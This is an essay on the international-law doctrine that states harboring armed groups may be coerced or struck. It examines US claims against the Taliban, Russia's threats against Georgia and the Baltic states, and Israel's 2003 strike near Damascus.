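# How Russia, Israel, Colombia and Other States Copied the Harboring Doctrine, and Whether an AI Version Would Be Copied

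## What a harboring claim is and how the United States used it in 2001

A harboring claim is the claim that a state shelters or tolerates a dangerous group on its territory, and that another state may therefore coerce or strike it. The best-known example is the case the United States made against the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of Afghanistan in 2001. Al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's militant organization, ran training camps there. On 11 September, its members hijacked four airliners and killed almost 3,000 people in the United States. The US government announced that it would treat those who harbor terrorists like the terrorists themselves. This position is the harboring doctrine. Within a month, the United States was at war with both al-Qaeda and the Taliban.

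Other governments made harboring claims before 2001. Russia, Israel, Colombia and others have made them since, some to justify strikes and some to support threats. A government could also make such a claim about a dangerous AI project in another country. In each case, an accusing state makes the claim against a host state, whose territory contains the group, base or facility.

### The case against the Taliban

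Bush (2001) stated the first version of the doctrine in *Address to the Nation on the Terrorist Attacks*, on the evening of 11 September. He said his government would "make no distinction" between the terrorists who committed the attacks and "those who harbor them". He did not name any group or country.

Nine days after the attacks, Bush (2001) said in *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress* that the evidence pointed to al-Qaeda, and he accused the Taliban of "sponsoring and sheltering and supplying terrorists". He demanded that the Taliban hand over al-Qaeda's leaders and every other terrorist in the country, close the training camps permanently, and let Americans inspect the camps to confirm they had closed. He also demanded that they free unjustly imprisoned foreigners and protect foreign journalists, diplomats and aid workers. The last two demands had little to do with the attacks.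 Bush ruled out negotiation and said that if the Taliban did not hand over the terrorists, they would "share in their fate". The United States would regard any nation that continued to harbor or support terrorism as a "hostile regime".

On the day of the speech, Afghanistan's Islamic leaders asked their government to "persuade" bin Laden to leave the country, and US officials replied that this was not enough, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Bush Vows Firm ‘Justice,’ Lists Demands to Taliban*.

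The strikes began on 7 October, seventeen days after the demands. The same day, the US ambassador to the United Nations, John Negroponte, sent the Security Council an Article 51 letter, the report a state files when it claims to be using force in self-defense. In his *Letter dated 7 October 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (2001), barely more than a page long, Negroponte wrote that Washington had "clear and compelling information" that al-Qaeda had a central role in the September 11 attacks. He included none of that information and conceded that "there is still much we do not know". He also reserved the right to take "further actions with respect to other organizations and other States".

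Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, told reporters that that last sentence had "caused some anxiety among the membership", according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. American officials had assured him that it was not a prediction and only kept their options open. The strikes on Afghanistan themselves drew little opposition. In a statement on 8 October, which the US government's International Information Programs published as *U.N. Secretary-General Affirms U.S. Right to Self-Defense* (2001), Annan recalled that the Council had reaffirmed the right of self-defense after the 11 September attacks. The Taliban lost power before the end of the year.

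### The five parts of a harboring claim

The American case, like any other harboring claim, has five parts. An accusing state can argue each part well or badly, or leave it out.

| Part | What the accusing state has to establish | The Afghan case |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or threat | The group has attacked, or is about to | The attacks of 11 September, and a continuing danger to Americans |
| Link to the territory | The group operates from the host state's soil | Al-Qaeda's camps and base of operations in Taliban-held areas |
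| Fault | The host state supports the group, permits it, or fails to stop it | A Taliban "decision" to let al-Qaeda use the territory, and a refusal to change course |
| Demand | The host state knew what it had to do and had a chance to do it | The public list of 20 September |
| Remedy | The response fits the attack and the fault | Strikes on al-Qaeda's camps and on Taliban military installations |

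In the Afghan case the attack was beyond dispute, and the link to the territory was nearly so, since Afghan clerics had asked the Taliban to persuade bin Laden to leave the country. The American argument was mainly about fault. Negroponte alleged that the Taliban had permitted al-Qaeda to use their territory and that this permission had made the attacks possible. He did not allege that they had planned the attacks or known of them in advance. Bush had gone further in his speech to Congress, saying that by aiding and abetting murder the Taliban regime was "committing murder".

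Fault matters because it determines whom the accusing state can justify striking. If a host state is merely too weak to expel a group, the accusing state has at best a reason to strike the group. To strike the host state's own army, as the United States did, it needs to show that the host state took the group's side, or at least chose to let it operate. A government that copies the American wording can easily go from accusing a host state of weakness to accusing it of siding with the group or tolerating it. It can also cite a feared attack instead of a real one, a few fugitives instead of a base, or an impossible demand instead of a serious one, and the claim will sound much the same.

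### The ban on force and the right of self-defense

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, a study by the international lawyers Brunnée and Toope (2017), lists two exceptions. The Security Council may authorize force under Chapter VII of the Charter, and a state may defend itself against an armed attack. Article 51 preserves this right of self-defense, which it calls "inherent". A defending state may use only necessary and proportionate force, and it must immediately report its actions to the Council.

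The letters states send under the reporting duty are useful evidence of what they believe the law permits. Brunnée and Toope rely on them for this because a government has to commit itself to a legal reason in an Article 51 letter, whereas it can say almost anything in a speech. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, has also treated a government's failure to send a letter as a possible sign that it did not believe it was acting in self-defense.

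The wording of Article 51 does not limit armed attacks to those by states. The hard question about harboring is what a host state must have done, or failed to do, before another state may use force on its territory.

### When a group's violence becomes the host state's problem

For a long time the leading answer was a strict one from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, usually known as the Nicaragua case. Nicaragua had sued the United States for backing the contras, rebels who were fighting its government. The United States maintained that Nicaragua was helping rebels in El Salvador, and that American action was collective defense of El Salvador and its neighbors. The judges therefore had to decide when a group's acts count as those of its foreign backer, and when a backer's help amounts to an armed attack.

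Lawyers call the first of these questions attribution, which means treating the acts of a private group as legally the acts of a state. The Court required that the state have "effective control" of the operations in which the wrongs occurred. Washington had financed, trained and equipped the contras. The Court held that this would not be enough without further proof of control, even if Washington had also picked their targets and planned their operations.

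The Court was nearly as strict about what counts as an armed attack. A state commits one if it sends armed bands into another country to do violence on the scale of a regular military assault. Giving rebels weapons, logistics or other support does not qualify. Such help is still illegal, and the state harmed by it may take proportionate counter-measures. But the Court held that it did not give a third state, such as the United States, the right to intervene by force. Judges Stephen Schwebel and Robert Jennings dissented on this point. Jennings objected that the ruling seemed to let a government do anything for a rebel army, short of sending its own troops, without facing a lawful armed response. His objection is fair, and much of the pressure to loosen the rule since then has come from the same worry.

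Nicaragua also argued before the International Court of Justice that the United States was using self-defense as a pretext for imposing its will on Nicaragua. The Court answered that if the facts supported a right of self-defense, a further motive, even a decisive one, would not cancel that right. Proof of an ulterior motive is therefore not enough to defeat a harboring claim in law.

The American case of 2001 was weak by the 1986 standard. Letting al-Qaeda run camps falls far short of effective control of its operations, and Negroponte did not claim such control. Brunnée and Toope read the American and British letters as resting in effect on a looser idea, the host state's "substantial involvement" in the attack. That phrase comes from the UN General Assembly's 1974 *Definition of Aggression*, a list of acts meant to guide the Security Council. Two items on the list concern what a state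 lets others do.

- Article 3(f) covers a state that has placed its territory at the disposal of another state and allows that other state to use it for aggression against a third.
- Article 3(g) covers a state that sends armed bands, irregulars or mercenaries to carry out grave acts of force against another state, or that is substantially involved in such acts.

Ordinary harboring fits neither Article 3(f) nor Article 3(g) well. Article 3(f) covers permission, which is close to what Washington accused the Taliban of giving, but it applies only where the guest is another state. Article 3(g) applies to armed groups but requires more than permission. Wilmshurst's *Definition of Aggression*, an introductory note for the UN, explains that governments reached agreement only by limiting the text to "sending" armed groups and dropping earlier language about organizing and supporting them. The two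 articles also differ in legal standing. The Court has accepted Article 3(g) as customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states, while Wilmshurst describes the status of the Definition as a whole as controversial. Article 6 of the Definition leaves the Charter's rules on lawful force unchanged, so a state that comes within Article 3(f) does not automatically become a lawful target under Article 51.

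Brunnée and Toope find that state practice has changed since 2001, with much wider acceptance that a non-state group can commit an armed attack and a broader reading of "substantial involvement." The Court, however, has kept its narrow view in several later decisions. An accusing state that claims a broad right of self-defense and a target that argues for a narrow one can therefore both find respectable support.

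### What Resolutions 1368 and 1373 do and do not permit

States that make harboring claims often cite two Security Council resolutions from September 2001. In *Resolution 1368 (2001)*, adopted unanimously the day after the attacks, the Council stressed that those responsible for "aiding, supporting or harbouring" the perpetrators "will be held accountable". It did not specify who would hold them accountable, or how. The sentence also concerns only the attacks of 11 September, so a government cannot rely on it against a different enemy.

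Resolution 1373 is general and permanent. The Council adopted it in a three-minute meeting late on the night of 28 September, and the UN's press release, *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), gives the full text. Every state must refrain from any support for terrorists, "active or passive", deny them safe haven, and keep them from using its territory against other states. These duties bind all UN members because the Council acted under Chapter VII. A 1970 General Assembly declaration, which the Council recalled in the preamble, had already stated a duty not to acquiesce in such use of territory.

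Resolution 1373 forbids states to give terrorists safe haven, but it does not authorize other states to use force against a country that does. It mentions the right of self-defense only in the preamble, where the Security Council reaffirmed the right "as recognized by the Charter" and so did not change the conditions for using it. To enforce the resolution, the Council set up a committee to receive reports from governments and declared that it was determined to take "all necessary steps". The Washington Institute, a US think tank, noted that the Council can punish states that do not comply with economic and diplomatic sanctions under Article 41 of the Charter or military action under Article 42. Individual states cannot exercise those powers on their own.

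A government that lets a terrorist group's banker live in its capital breaches Resolution 1373. Another state may protest, complain to the Security Council, or respond with measures short of force. It may not bomb the capital on that ground, because harboring a financier is not an armed attack. To use force, it must separately satisfy Article 51. In several later harboring claims, the accusing state skips this step. It cites the duty in Resolution 1373 and, a sentence later, the right of self-defense, which leaves the impression that a breach of the duty triggers the right.

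There is a case for reading the resolutions more broadly, since the Council adopted both when an American response was plainly coming, mentioned self-defense in each, and did not condemn the war that followed. This is decent evidence that governments accepted the Afghan campaign, but poor evidence of a standing permission to strike any state that harbors terrorists, because the Council could have written that permission into Resolution 1373 and did not.

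### The unwilling-or-unable test

Some governments and lawyers defend strikes on foreign soil without blaming the host state for the attack. They rely on the unwilling-or-unable test, which *Unwilling or Unable* (Deeks 2012) sets out. The test applies when a state suffers an armed attack by a group based abroad and concludes that it needs to use force against the continuing threat. Before acting without the host state's consent, the attacked state must find out whether the host state is willing and able to deal with the group itself. If so, the attacked state must leave the job to the host state. If not, it may use the force necessary and proportionate to suppress the group.

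Deeks traces the test to the law of neutrality, which governs countries that stay out of other countries' wars, and argues that more than a century of practice supports it. She also thinks the test as it stands has too little content to restrain anyone. States have not settled whether the attacked state must first ask the host state to act, how long it must wait for an answer, or what happens if the host state offers a plan the attacked state considers inadequate. Brunnée and Toope go further and deny that the test is part of customary law. They worry that the accusing state applies it to its own case and nobody can effectively review the result. How many states accept the test is also disputed.

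People often conflate the unwilling-or-unable test with the harboring doctrine, but the United States did not invoke the test in its letter of October 2001. It did so in September 2014, when it began striking the Islamic State group in Syria, whose government was fighting the same group. Under the harboring doctrine, the host state is at fault and its forces may become targets. The unwilling-or-unable test may require even a blameless but weak government to put up with strikes on its territory, but the force has to be aimed at the group. A state that relies on the test and then hits the host state's army needs a further justification.

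## How a harboring claim supports a threat: Russia and Georgia, 2002

On 11 September 2002, the first anniversary of the attacks on the United States, President Vladimir Putin threatened to use force on the territory of Georgia, Russia's southern neighbor. Chechen fighters had been sheltering in the Pankisi Gorge in eastern Georgia, and Putin held the Georgian government responsible for stopping them. Russia never carried out the strikes he threatened that day, but within a month Georgia had given it several of the things it wanted.

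### Fighters and refugees in the gorge

The gorge is eleven miles long and lies about 25 miles south of the Russian border. Most of its 7,500 inhabitants were Kists, ethnic Chechens whose families had long lived in Georgia. The Congressional Research Service reports that up to 6,000 Chechens fled there, many to relatives, when Russia's second war in Chechnya intensified in late 1999. About 3,800 refugees were living in the gorge in August 2002, when the UN refugee agency, UNHCR (2002), suspended its aid because of rising insecurity.

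Fighters came too, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Georgian government tended to tolerate former rebels as long as they stayed inactive and peaceful. President Eduard Shevardnadze publicly denied for months that any fighters were in Georgia. In 2001 he admitted that a limited number were there under the Chechen commander Ruslan Gelayev, and he later accused the Russian army of deliberately driving more across the border. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, called these shifting accounts "a godsend for Moscow".

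### The air raids and Georgia's police operation

Georgia began reporting air raids that summer. The United Nations' *Letter dated 30 July 2002 from the Permanent Representative of Georgia* (2002) alleges that an aircraft from Russia had bombed Georgian territory the night before. More reports followed in August, and Russia denied them.

The denials are hard to believe. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to which both countries belong, kept monitors on the Georgian side of the border. They confirmed a raid on 2 August, according to CACI Analyst (2002), a bulletin on the region. On 23 August, the OSCE (2002) reported that a patrol south of Chechnya had watched numerous aircraft fly from north to south early that day, then saw flashes and heard a detonation several minutes later. Georgian officials said one man had died and seven people were wounded. The Russian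 side suggested that a security operation by US-trained Georgian troops might have caused the explosions, but CACI Analyst (2002) noted that the operation was not due to start for another two days.

On 25 August, Shevardnadze ordered his interior ministry to clear the gorge of fighters and criminal gangs. Devdariani (2002) reported in *Georgian security operation proceeds in the Pankisi Gorge* that about 2,500 troops were patrolling it by early September, and that only residents and registered refugees could enter. The troops met no resistance and caught almost nobody. By 12 September, Georgia claimed to have arrested ten criminals and one Arab-born French citizen with alleged terrorist links, according to RFE/RL (2002).

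Putin had already objected in a letter to Shevardnadze on 4 September. According to the summary in Civil Georgia's *Putin Slams “Peaceful Squeezing Out” of Terrorists from Pankisi* (2002), he called it unacceptable to squeeze the fighters out peacefully and wanted Georgia to disarm them, arrest them and send them to Russia.

### Putin's statement of 11 September

A week later, Putin made his demands public at a meeting of security officials in Sochi. Sergei Lavrov, then Russia's UN ambassador, sent the full text to the secretary-general and asked him to circulate it as a Security Council document (Lavrov, 2002, *Letter dated 11 September 2002 from the Permanent Representative*).

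Putin began with the anniversary of the September 11 attacks. He mentioned the American dead alongside the hundreds of Russians who had died in apartment bombings and other attacks, and he said that al-Qaeda was active in Chechnya. He was inviting Americans to see the gorge as a smaller version of Afghanistan, whether or not Washington's example had motivated him.

Putin's claim contains all five parts of a harboring claim, but some are much stronger than others. The attack is the weakest. Putin referred to "bandit sorties and attacks" on Russian regions near the border, but the only one he described was an attempt to cross into Russia at the end of June, which he said had failed. He gave no casualties for any raid from Georgia. The apartment bombings had killed hundreds in 1999, but he did not say that anyone had launched them from Georgia, only that the people responsible had since "dug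 in" there.

The link to Georgian territory was much stronger, because the Georgian government had by then admitted that fighters were present.

Putin spoke of enclaves beyond the control of national governments that were "unable or unwilling" to counter terrorism, and he called the gorge one such place. He never said which word applied to Georgia. The threat has three conditions: that Georgia is unable to create a security zone along the border, that it "continues to ignore" Resolution 1373, and that it fails to end the raids. The first condition accuses Georgia of weakness and the second of defiance. Even a government that was doing its best could meet the first and third conditions and face Russian strikes.

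In the same sentence, Putin went from Georgia's duty under Resolution 1373 to Russia's right to act under Article 51, without arguing that the raids amounted to an armed attack. The omission matters for the threat as well as for any later strike, because the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a threat of force is unlawful if the force itself would be.

Georgia could meet some of Putin's demands but not others. It could extradite the fighters its own police had arrested after the failed crossing, and Putin complained that it had not. He also demanded the immediate extradition of people who had helped prepare the attacks of 11 September 2001. He named none of them and cited only unspecified "foreign information sources" as evidence, so Georgia had no way of knowing whom to extradite. His demand for the apartment bombers was better supported. Georgia sent one suspect to Russia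 in April 2002 and another that December, and a Russian court convicted both after a closed trial. But nobody has independently investigated the bombings, which helped the Kremlin justify the second Chechen war.

Putin proposed a fairly restrained remedy. He asked the General Staff whether it would be possible and expedient to strike "reliably identified terrorist bases during pursuit operations", and he asked the defense ministry to plan special operations in case the fighters tried to cross again. The proposed targets did not include Georgian forces, which put his position closer to the unwilling-or-unable test than to the harboring doctrine. He ended by saying that none of this would be necessary if Georgia controlled its own territory, and that he hoped to agree on joint measures with Shevardnadze in October.

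An Article 51 letter usually reports force a state has already used, but Lavrov's letter announced only force that Russia might use later. Russia denied carrying out the deadly bombing raids in August, though it almost certainly did. Because it denied the raids, it could not also defend them as self-defense, and it never had to give a legal reason for them.

### Georgia's reply

Shevardnadze answered in a letter to the UN, which Georgia's ambassador there forwarded four days after the threat. The letter, in Adamia (2002), *Identical letters dated 15 September 2002 from the Permanent Representative of Georgia*, makes four main points.

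1. **Russia caused the problem.** Shevardnadze wrote that Russian forces "could not or would not" keep their war inside Russia, which turned Putin's phrase around. He said that Russia had methodically squeezed armed men out into Georgia and had let some through official Russian checkpoints.
2. **Monitors had seen no threat from Georgia.** The OSCE mission, which included Russian observers, had shown in his view that no danger to Russia came across the border. It had also recorded numerous Russian violations of Georgian airspace, and Moscow refused a joint investigation of the bombings.
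3. **Article 51 did not apply.** Georgia had not attacked Russia, and most of the armed men crossing back and forth were Russian citizens.
4. **Anyone could check.** Georgia would receive a group of OSCE experts, Russians among them, who could visit "any site at any time" and report on what they found.

Putin had partly conceded the first point himself. In a separate letter to the members of the Security Council, he wrote that Russia's success in Chechnya had "forced the guerrillas to move their bases to Georgia", as RFE/RL (2002) reported on 13 September. He presented this as an achievement, but it was also an admission that Georgia had not invited them. Shevardnadze offered no proof beyond "available materials" that Russian commanders had pushed the fighters south on purpose.

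The second point was good evidence about the bombings but poor evidence about the fighters. The monitors were watching the border, 25 miles from the gorge, and could easily have missed small groups on mountain paths at night.

Shevardnadze had the better argument on Article 51, though he put it too narrowly. He denied that Georgia had attacked, but this did not settle the question because Putin had accused the fighters, not the Georgian state. A stronger reply would have been that a failed border crossing is not an armed attack, whoever attempts it.

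The most useful part of the letter was Georgia's offer to give Russia's own experts access for an inspection. A government that wanted to protect a terrorist base would not normally volunteer this. The Taliban had not granted access to the camps in Afghanistan when Bush demanded it a year earlier. By the time Georgia made its offer, however, most of the fighters had probably left.

Shevardnadze also brought up the 1992–1993 war in Abkhazia, a region breaking away from Georgia. He wrote that Chechen fighters had joined the war against Georgia with help from the Russian special services. One of the Chechen leaders was Shamil Basayev, whom Russia now regarded as the chief terrorist it faced. When Georgia protested at the time, Moscow replied that it was not responsible for "volunteers" and that Georgia must secure its own borders.

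### How far each side was right about the fighters

Russia was right that the gorge had been a base, and a much larger one than Georgia had admitted. On the day of Putin's statement, Shevardnadze told reporters that about 40 criminals remained there and all large armed groups had gone. In January 2003, a Georgian ministry acknowledged that the gorge had sheltered around 700 Chechen fighters and 100 Arabs until the previous year, according to the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR). It said the Arabs' commander might have had links to bin Laden and the group had run a satellite communications center.

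Putin had also reasonably asked where the fighters were, since Georgia admitted that hundreds had been in the gorge but could show almost no arrests. He said that they had dispersed along the border and were preparing new attacks. A resident of Duisi, a village in the gorge, interviewed for IWPR's *Georgia and Russia Step Back from Brink*, confirmed that they had scattered. On 26 September one of the groups, Gelayev's, fought Russian forces at Galashki in Ingushetia, the Russian region next to Chechnya. Roddy Scott, a British cameraman, died there, and villagers said they had seen him earlier in Duisi. So Shevardnadze may well have been telling the truth when he said that the large groups had left, but at least one of them had gone to fight in Russia.

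Georgia was right about the bombs, about where the fighters came from, and that it had not sent the fighters. But it was at fault for tolerating armed men on the condition that they stayed quiet, which it could not enforce, and for misleading Russia about how many there were. That probably breached Resolution 1373 and gave Russia grounds for protest, but it would not have justified air strikes.

### The American and European responses

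The United States accepted much of Russia's account of the facts but rejected its remedy. In May 2002, Bush and Putin had issued a joint statement that expressed hope that terrorists would be removed from Georgia and promised to uphold Georgian sovereignty. The same month, US special operations troops began to train and equip Georgian forces so that the government could take control of the gorge. The program cost $64 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-Russia ties jolted by crisis in Georgia*, and trained roughly 2,000 soldiers before it ended in 2004. By running it, Washington supported Russia's claim that Georgia had a terrorist problem it could not handle alone, but weakened the case for Russia's remedy by showing that an outside power could help with Georgia's consent.

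After the raid of 23 August, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2002) deplored "the violation of Georgia's sovereignty" and contrasted the bombing, and Russia's denial of it, with Moscow's assurances that it respected Georgia. The Irish Times' *US 'deplores' Russian bombing raid in Georgia* reported that the press secretary, Ari Fleischer, quickly added that this did not mean relations with Russia were getting worse. When Putin made his threat in September, the State Department opposed any unilateral military action in Georgia. Bush said he had told Putin to give the Georgian troops a chance to do the job.

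Georgia's parliament appealed to the UN, NATO and the European Union for "real measures" of help. The OSCE, which Portugal's foreign minister chaired that year, opened urgent consultations and asked both governments to avoid anything that might raise tensions. It quoted Putin's warning in its statement but did not say whether Russia had a right to act on it. This neutrality was useful for mediation, but it meant treating Russia, which had made the threat, the same as Georgia.

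### Chisinau, and the question of Iraq

Georgia extradited five captured Chechens to Russia on 4 October. Two days later, Putin and Shevardnadze met at a summit of former Soviet states in Chisinau, Moldova. They agreed that their border guards would work together, and the threat of strikes receded.

By then Russia had obtained a Georgian military presence in the gorge, the five prisoners, and closer cooperation on the border. But it still lacked the joint operation on Georgian soil that it had sought since 1999, and Shevardnadze thought this was the real source of Putin's anger. The threat also failed to bring Georgia back toward Moscow. Shevardnadze's chief foreign policy adviser responded to it by calling for "a new security umbrella" with NATO, and in November Georgia formally asked to join the alliance.

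It is difficult to say how much of this resulted from Putin's threat. Georgia had sent in its troops after the bombing of 23 August, with American encouragement, more than two weeks before he spoke. The extraditions are the clearest result, since Georgia had held the men for weeks and handed them over just before the summit.

Some commentators suggested at the time that Putin was offering a trade: Russia would accept an American war in Iraq, and Washington would let Russia act in Georgia. The timing fits, since Putin spoke the day before Bush presented his case against Iraq to the UN General Assembly, and Washington needed Russia not to veto a resolution. But neither side did what such a trade would have required. The State Department objected to strikes on Georgia within two days. Russia voted in November for Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final chance to disarm, but so did every other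 member of the Security Council, including Syria. In early 2003 Russia opposed the invasion. Putin may have hoped that Washington's need for his vote would soften its reaction, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

### The killing in Qatar and the threat after Beslan

Russia's next confrontation with a host state was over Zelimkhan Yandarbiyev, a former acting president of separatist Chechnya who lived in Qatar. Qatar had refused to extradite him, and a Security Council committee had placed him on its al-Qaeda sanctions list in 2003. On 13 February 2004, a bomb under his car killed him in Doha. A Qatari court convicted two Russian agents of the murder and sentenced them to life in prison. The judge said they had acted on orders from the Russian leadership. Moscow said the men were in Qatar to gather intelligence and denied any part in the killing. Qatar sent them back to Russia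 later that year.

Russia could have made a public harboring claim here, and on some points it would have been stronger than the claim against Georgia. Russia knew where the man was and had asked Qatar to hand him over, and the UN had listed him. Instead, Russia denied responsibility, as it had for the air raids. One likely reason is that a public claim would have led others to ask what armed attack Qatar had made possible by housing an exile.

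In September 2004, militants seized a school in Beslan, in southern Russia, and more than 330 people died, over half of them children. Within days General Yuri Baluyevsky, the chief of the General Staff, said that Russia would take measures to destroy terrorist bases in any region of the world. Unlike Putin in 2002, who had named a country, a valley and a way to avoid the strikes, Baluyevsky named no host state and made no demand. The Beslan attackers had gathered in Ingushetia, inside Russia, so there was no obvious foreign base to hit. Britain and the United States had both given asylum to prominent Chechen separatists whom Moscow accused of terrorism, but Russia pursued them through protests and extradition requests.

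Georgia lost its best witnesses after Russia blocked the renewal of the OSCE border mission in December 2004. The mission's monitors had confirmed the 2002 raids.

### The accusation against the Baltic states in 2026

Russia has now brought Article 51 into a dispute with members of NATO. In late March 2026, Ukraine stepped up drone attacks on Russian oil facilities on the Baltic Sea, and several drones entered the airspace of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2026) reported that they were Ukrainian drones that had veered off course. Russia said that the Baltic governments had let them through. On 6 April, Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, said that the three Baltic countries had received a warning and would face "the consequences" if they ignored it.

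Sergei Shoigu, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, then said that either Western air defenses were extremely ineffective or these states were deliberately opening their airspace. In the second case, he argued, the right of self-defense under Article 51 applied. He gave no evidence for the second explanation, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia threatens action against Finland, Baltic states*. Shoigu was in one way more careful than Putin had been in 2002, because he tied the right of self-defense to deliberate permission and did not extend it to mere inability. He also left out a third possibility, raised by Ukraine's foreign minister, who said that Kyiv had intelligence suggesting that Russia was redirecting the drones on purpose.

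In May, Russia's foreign intelligence service went further, alleging that Latvia had agreed to let Ukraine launch drones from its soil and that Ukrainian drone troops were already at five Latvian bases. The Moscow Times' *Russia's spy agency claims Ukraine plans to launch drone attacks from Latvia* (2026) reported that the agency also said NATO membership would not protect "the accomplices of terrorists". Russia's ambassador repeated the threat in the Security Council. Latvia's envoy called the allegation "pure fiction", and the US deputy ambassador said her country would keep all its NATO commitments, according to Reuters' *Russia says Latvia could face retaliation despite NATO, drawing sharp US rebuke* (2026).

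This accusation differs from the Pankisi claim, although the word "terrorists" makes them sound alike. Russia is accusing the Baltic governments of helping Ukraine, a state whose drone units belong to its armed forces, in a war. Rules about sheltering private groups do not cover help to another state. The nearest provision is Article 3(f) of the *Definition of Aggression*, on lending territory to another state for aggression.

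To rely on it, Russia would have to prove that the Baltic states gave permission and that Ukraine's strikes are aggression. The second is nearly impossible to prove, because Russia invaded Ukraine. European Pravda's *Baltic states reject Russia's accusations of allowing Ukraine to use their airspace* (2026) reported that the Baltic foreign ministers said in April that Ukraine was defending itself in line with Article 51. Article 51 also protects collective self-defense, so other states may help the victim of an armed attack. Opening their airspace might make the Baltic states parties to the war, but it would not give Russia a right of self-defense against them.

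The evidence of permission is also thin. Xinhua's *Russia warns Baltic states of opening territory for strikes on Russia* (2026) reports that Mikhail Galuzin, a Russian deputy foreign minister, claimed in July to have verified information about air corridors for the drones. The Baltic governments have denied it every time, and their behavior fits the denial better than the accusation. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that NATO scrambled jets and the authorities told residents to seek shelter when at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace on the night before 11 November.

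Russia raised Estonia again on 23 November, when its foreign ministry summoned the Estonian chargé d'affaires and accused his government of tacitly letting Ukrainian drones use its airspace. The ministry said Russia had recorded such flights "objectively and provably" more than once, but gave no flight data in the announcement quoted in RIA Novosti's *Эстония предоставляет небо для пролетов украинских дронов, заявили в МИД* (2026). It also warned that the alleged flights could lead to open war, according to Daily Baltic's *Kuusk says Russia is playing victim with threats against Estonia* (2026).

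A week later, Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Grushko said that Russia would respond to Estonia's "hostile actions" with military-technical measures and take those actions into account in its military planning. Kommersant's *МИД РФ пообещал учесть «враждебные действия» Эстонии в военном планировании* (2026) noted that Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, had already said his country would not let anyone, including Ukraine, use its skies for attacks. In 2002, Georgia could at least make arrests and extradite prisoners, but Estonia has no comparable concession to make, because Russia is demanding that it stop something it says it is not doing.

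## How the meaning of harboring widens: Israel in Syria, Lebanon and Qatar

Israel has openly struck Syria, Lebanon and Qatar, accusing each of harboring Israel's enemies, and its ambassadors have defended the strikes in the Security Council. Russia never had to defend an attack on Georgia there, because it admitted none. Israeli governments justified strikes this way well before 2001, but since then they have also been able to cite the American war in Afghanistan and Resolution 1373.

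Israel held different conduct against each host state. In 2003 it accused Syria of training, funding and directing terrorists. In 2006 it blamed Lebanon for a raid by a group the Lebanese government did not control. In 2025 it bombed a compound in Qatar that housed leaders of Hamas, the Palestinian movement that had attacked Israel from Gaza two years earlier. The leaders were in Qatar to negotiate with Israel through Qatari mediators.

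### Syria, 2003: a camp near Damascus

On 4 October 2003, a suicide bomber killed 19 people in a beachfront restaurant in Haifa. Islamic Jihad, a Palestinian militant group headquartered in Damascus, claimed responsibility. Within a day, Israeli aircraft fired missiles at a camp near Ain es Saheb, about ten miles northwest of Damascus. Dawn reported that it was Israel's deepest strike inside Syria since the 1973 war.

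The strike injured at least one guard, according to *Sunday, October 5, 2003*, part of the Institute for Palestine Studies' chronology of the conflict. Israel said that Islamic Jihad, Hamas and other groups trained recruits at the camp, while Syria called it a civilian site. The Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine–General Command, another Palestinian armed group, said the camp was its own former base. This last account is the most plausible, because missiles on a busy training camp would probably have hurt more people. It does not help Syria much, since it means that an armed group had once used the site.

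Syria held a seat on the Security Council that year and obtained an emergency meeting the same day. At the UN Security Council's *4836th meeting* (2003), Israel's ambassador, Dan Gillerman, accused Syria of giving terrorist groups safe harbor, training, money and logistical help, partly in Syrian army bases. He offered more detail than Negroponte had given about the Taliban in 2001:

- He said that the leader of Islamic Jihad, Ramadan Shallah, operated freely in Damascus and had sent hundreds of thousands of dollars from there to the group's members.
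- He named three men who he said had passed instructions from Damascus to cells in the West Bank and Gaza, and said that one of them had admitted involvement in many attacks.
- He quoted a Radio Damascus broadcast of January 2002, which boasted that Syria had made its soil "a training camp, a safe haven and an arms depot" for Palestinian revolutionaries.

The broadcast is the hardest of these for Syria to explain away because it came from Syrian state radio, but it doesn't prove anything about any particular camp. If the rest was true, Syria was far more involved in the violence of the groups it hosted than Washington said the Taliban had been in al-Qaeda's. Passing on instructions for attacks is much closer to "substantial involvement" than allowing a group to run a camp is.

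Gillerman made a weaker case for linking the Haifa bombing to the camp Israel hit. He did not say that the bomber had trained at Ain es Saheb or that anyone there had planned the attack. He described the camp as one of several such facilities and said the strike was meant to prevent further attacks and to encourage Syria to settle its dispute with Israel through negotiations. The second aim may be politically sensible, but the right of self-defense does not cover it.

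He cited Resolution 1373 and Article 51, and he used the Afghan precedent directly. He said that Syria's request for a debate was comparable only to a request from the Taliban, and that Syria should count itself fortunate that it had not yet faced international action as part of the campaign against terrorism.

Most of the Council disagreed with him about the strike. Spain, France, China, Bulgaria, Chile, Mexico and Pakistan said it violated international law or the UN Charter. Britain and Germany called it unacceptable, although the British ambassador also said that others were permitting terrorists to attack Israel and that Resolution 1373 placed a heavy responsibility on anyone able to stop them. Most Council members also condemned the Haifa bombing. Kofi Annan said he "strongly deplores" the strike (United Nations, *Secretary-General Strongly Deplores Israeli Air Strike on Syrian Territory*,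 2003).

The United States took a different line. Negroponte, who was presiding over the Council that month and had signed the American Article 51 letter two years earlier, said that Syria was "on the wrong side of the war on terrorism" and had to stop harboring terrorist groups. He also asked all sides to avoid raising tension, and he repeated that appeal when a reporter asked whether Washington condemned the strike, according to the transcript in *Syria on "Wrong Side of War on Terrorism," U.S. Envoy Says* (US Mission to the UN, 2003). He did not call the strike lawful self-defense either.

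Syria had circulated a draft resolution that would "condemn strongly" the attack, as reported in Dawn's *UN Council goes into emergency session* (2003). Negroponte objected that the draft did not mention the Haifa bombing. He wanted any serious text to condemn the groups responsible and call for dismantling their infrastructure under Resolution 1373. Council members sent the draft to their capitals without setting a date for a vote.

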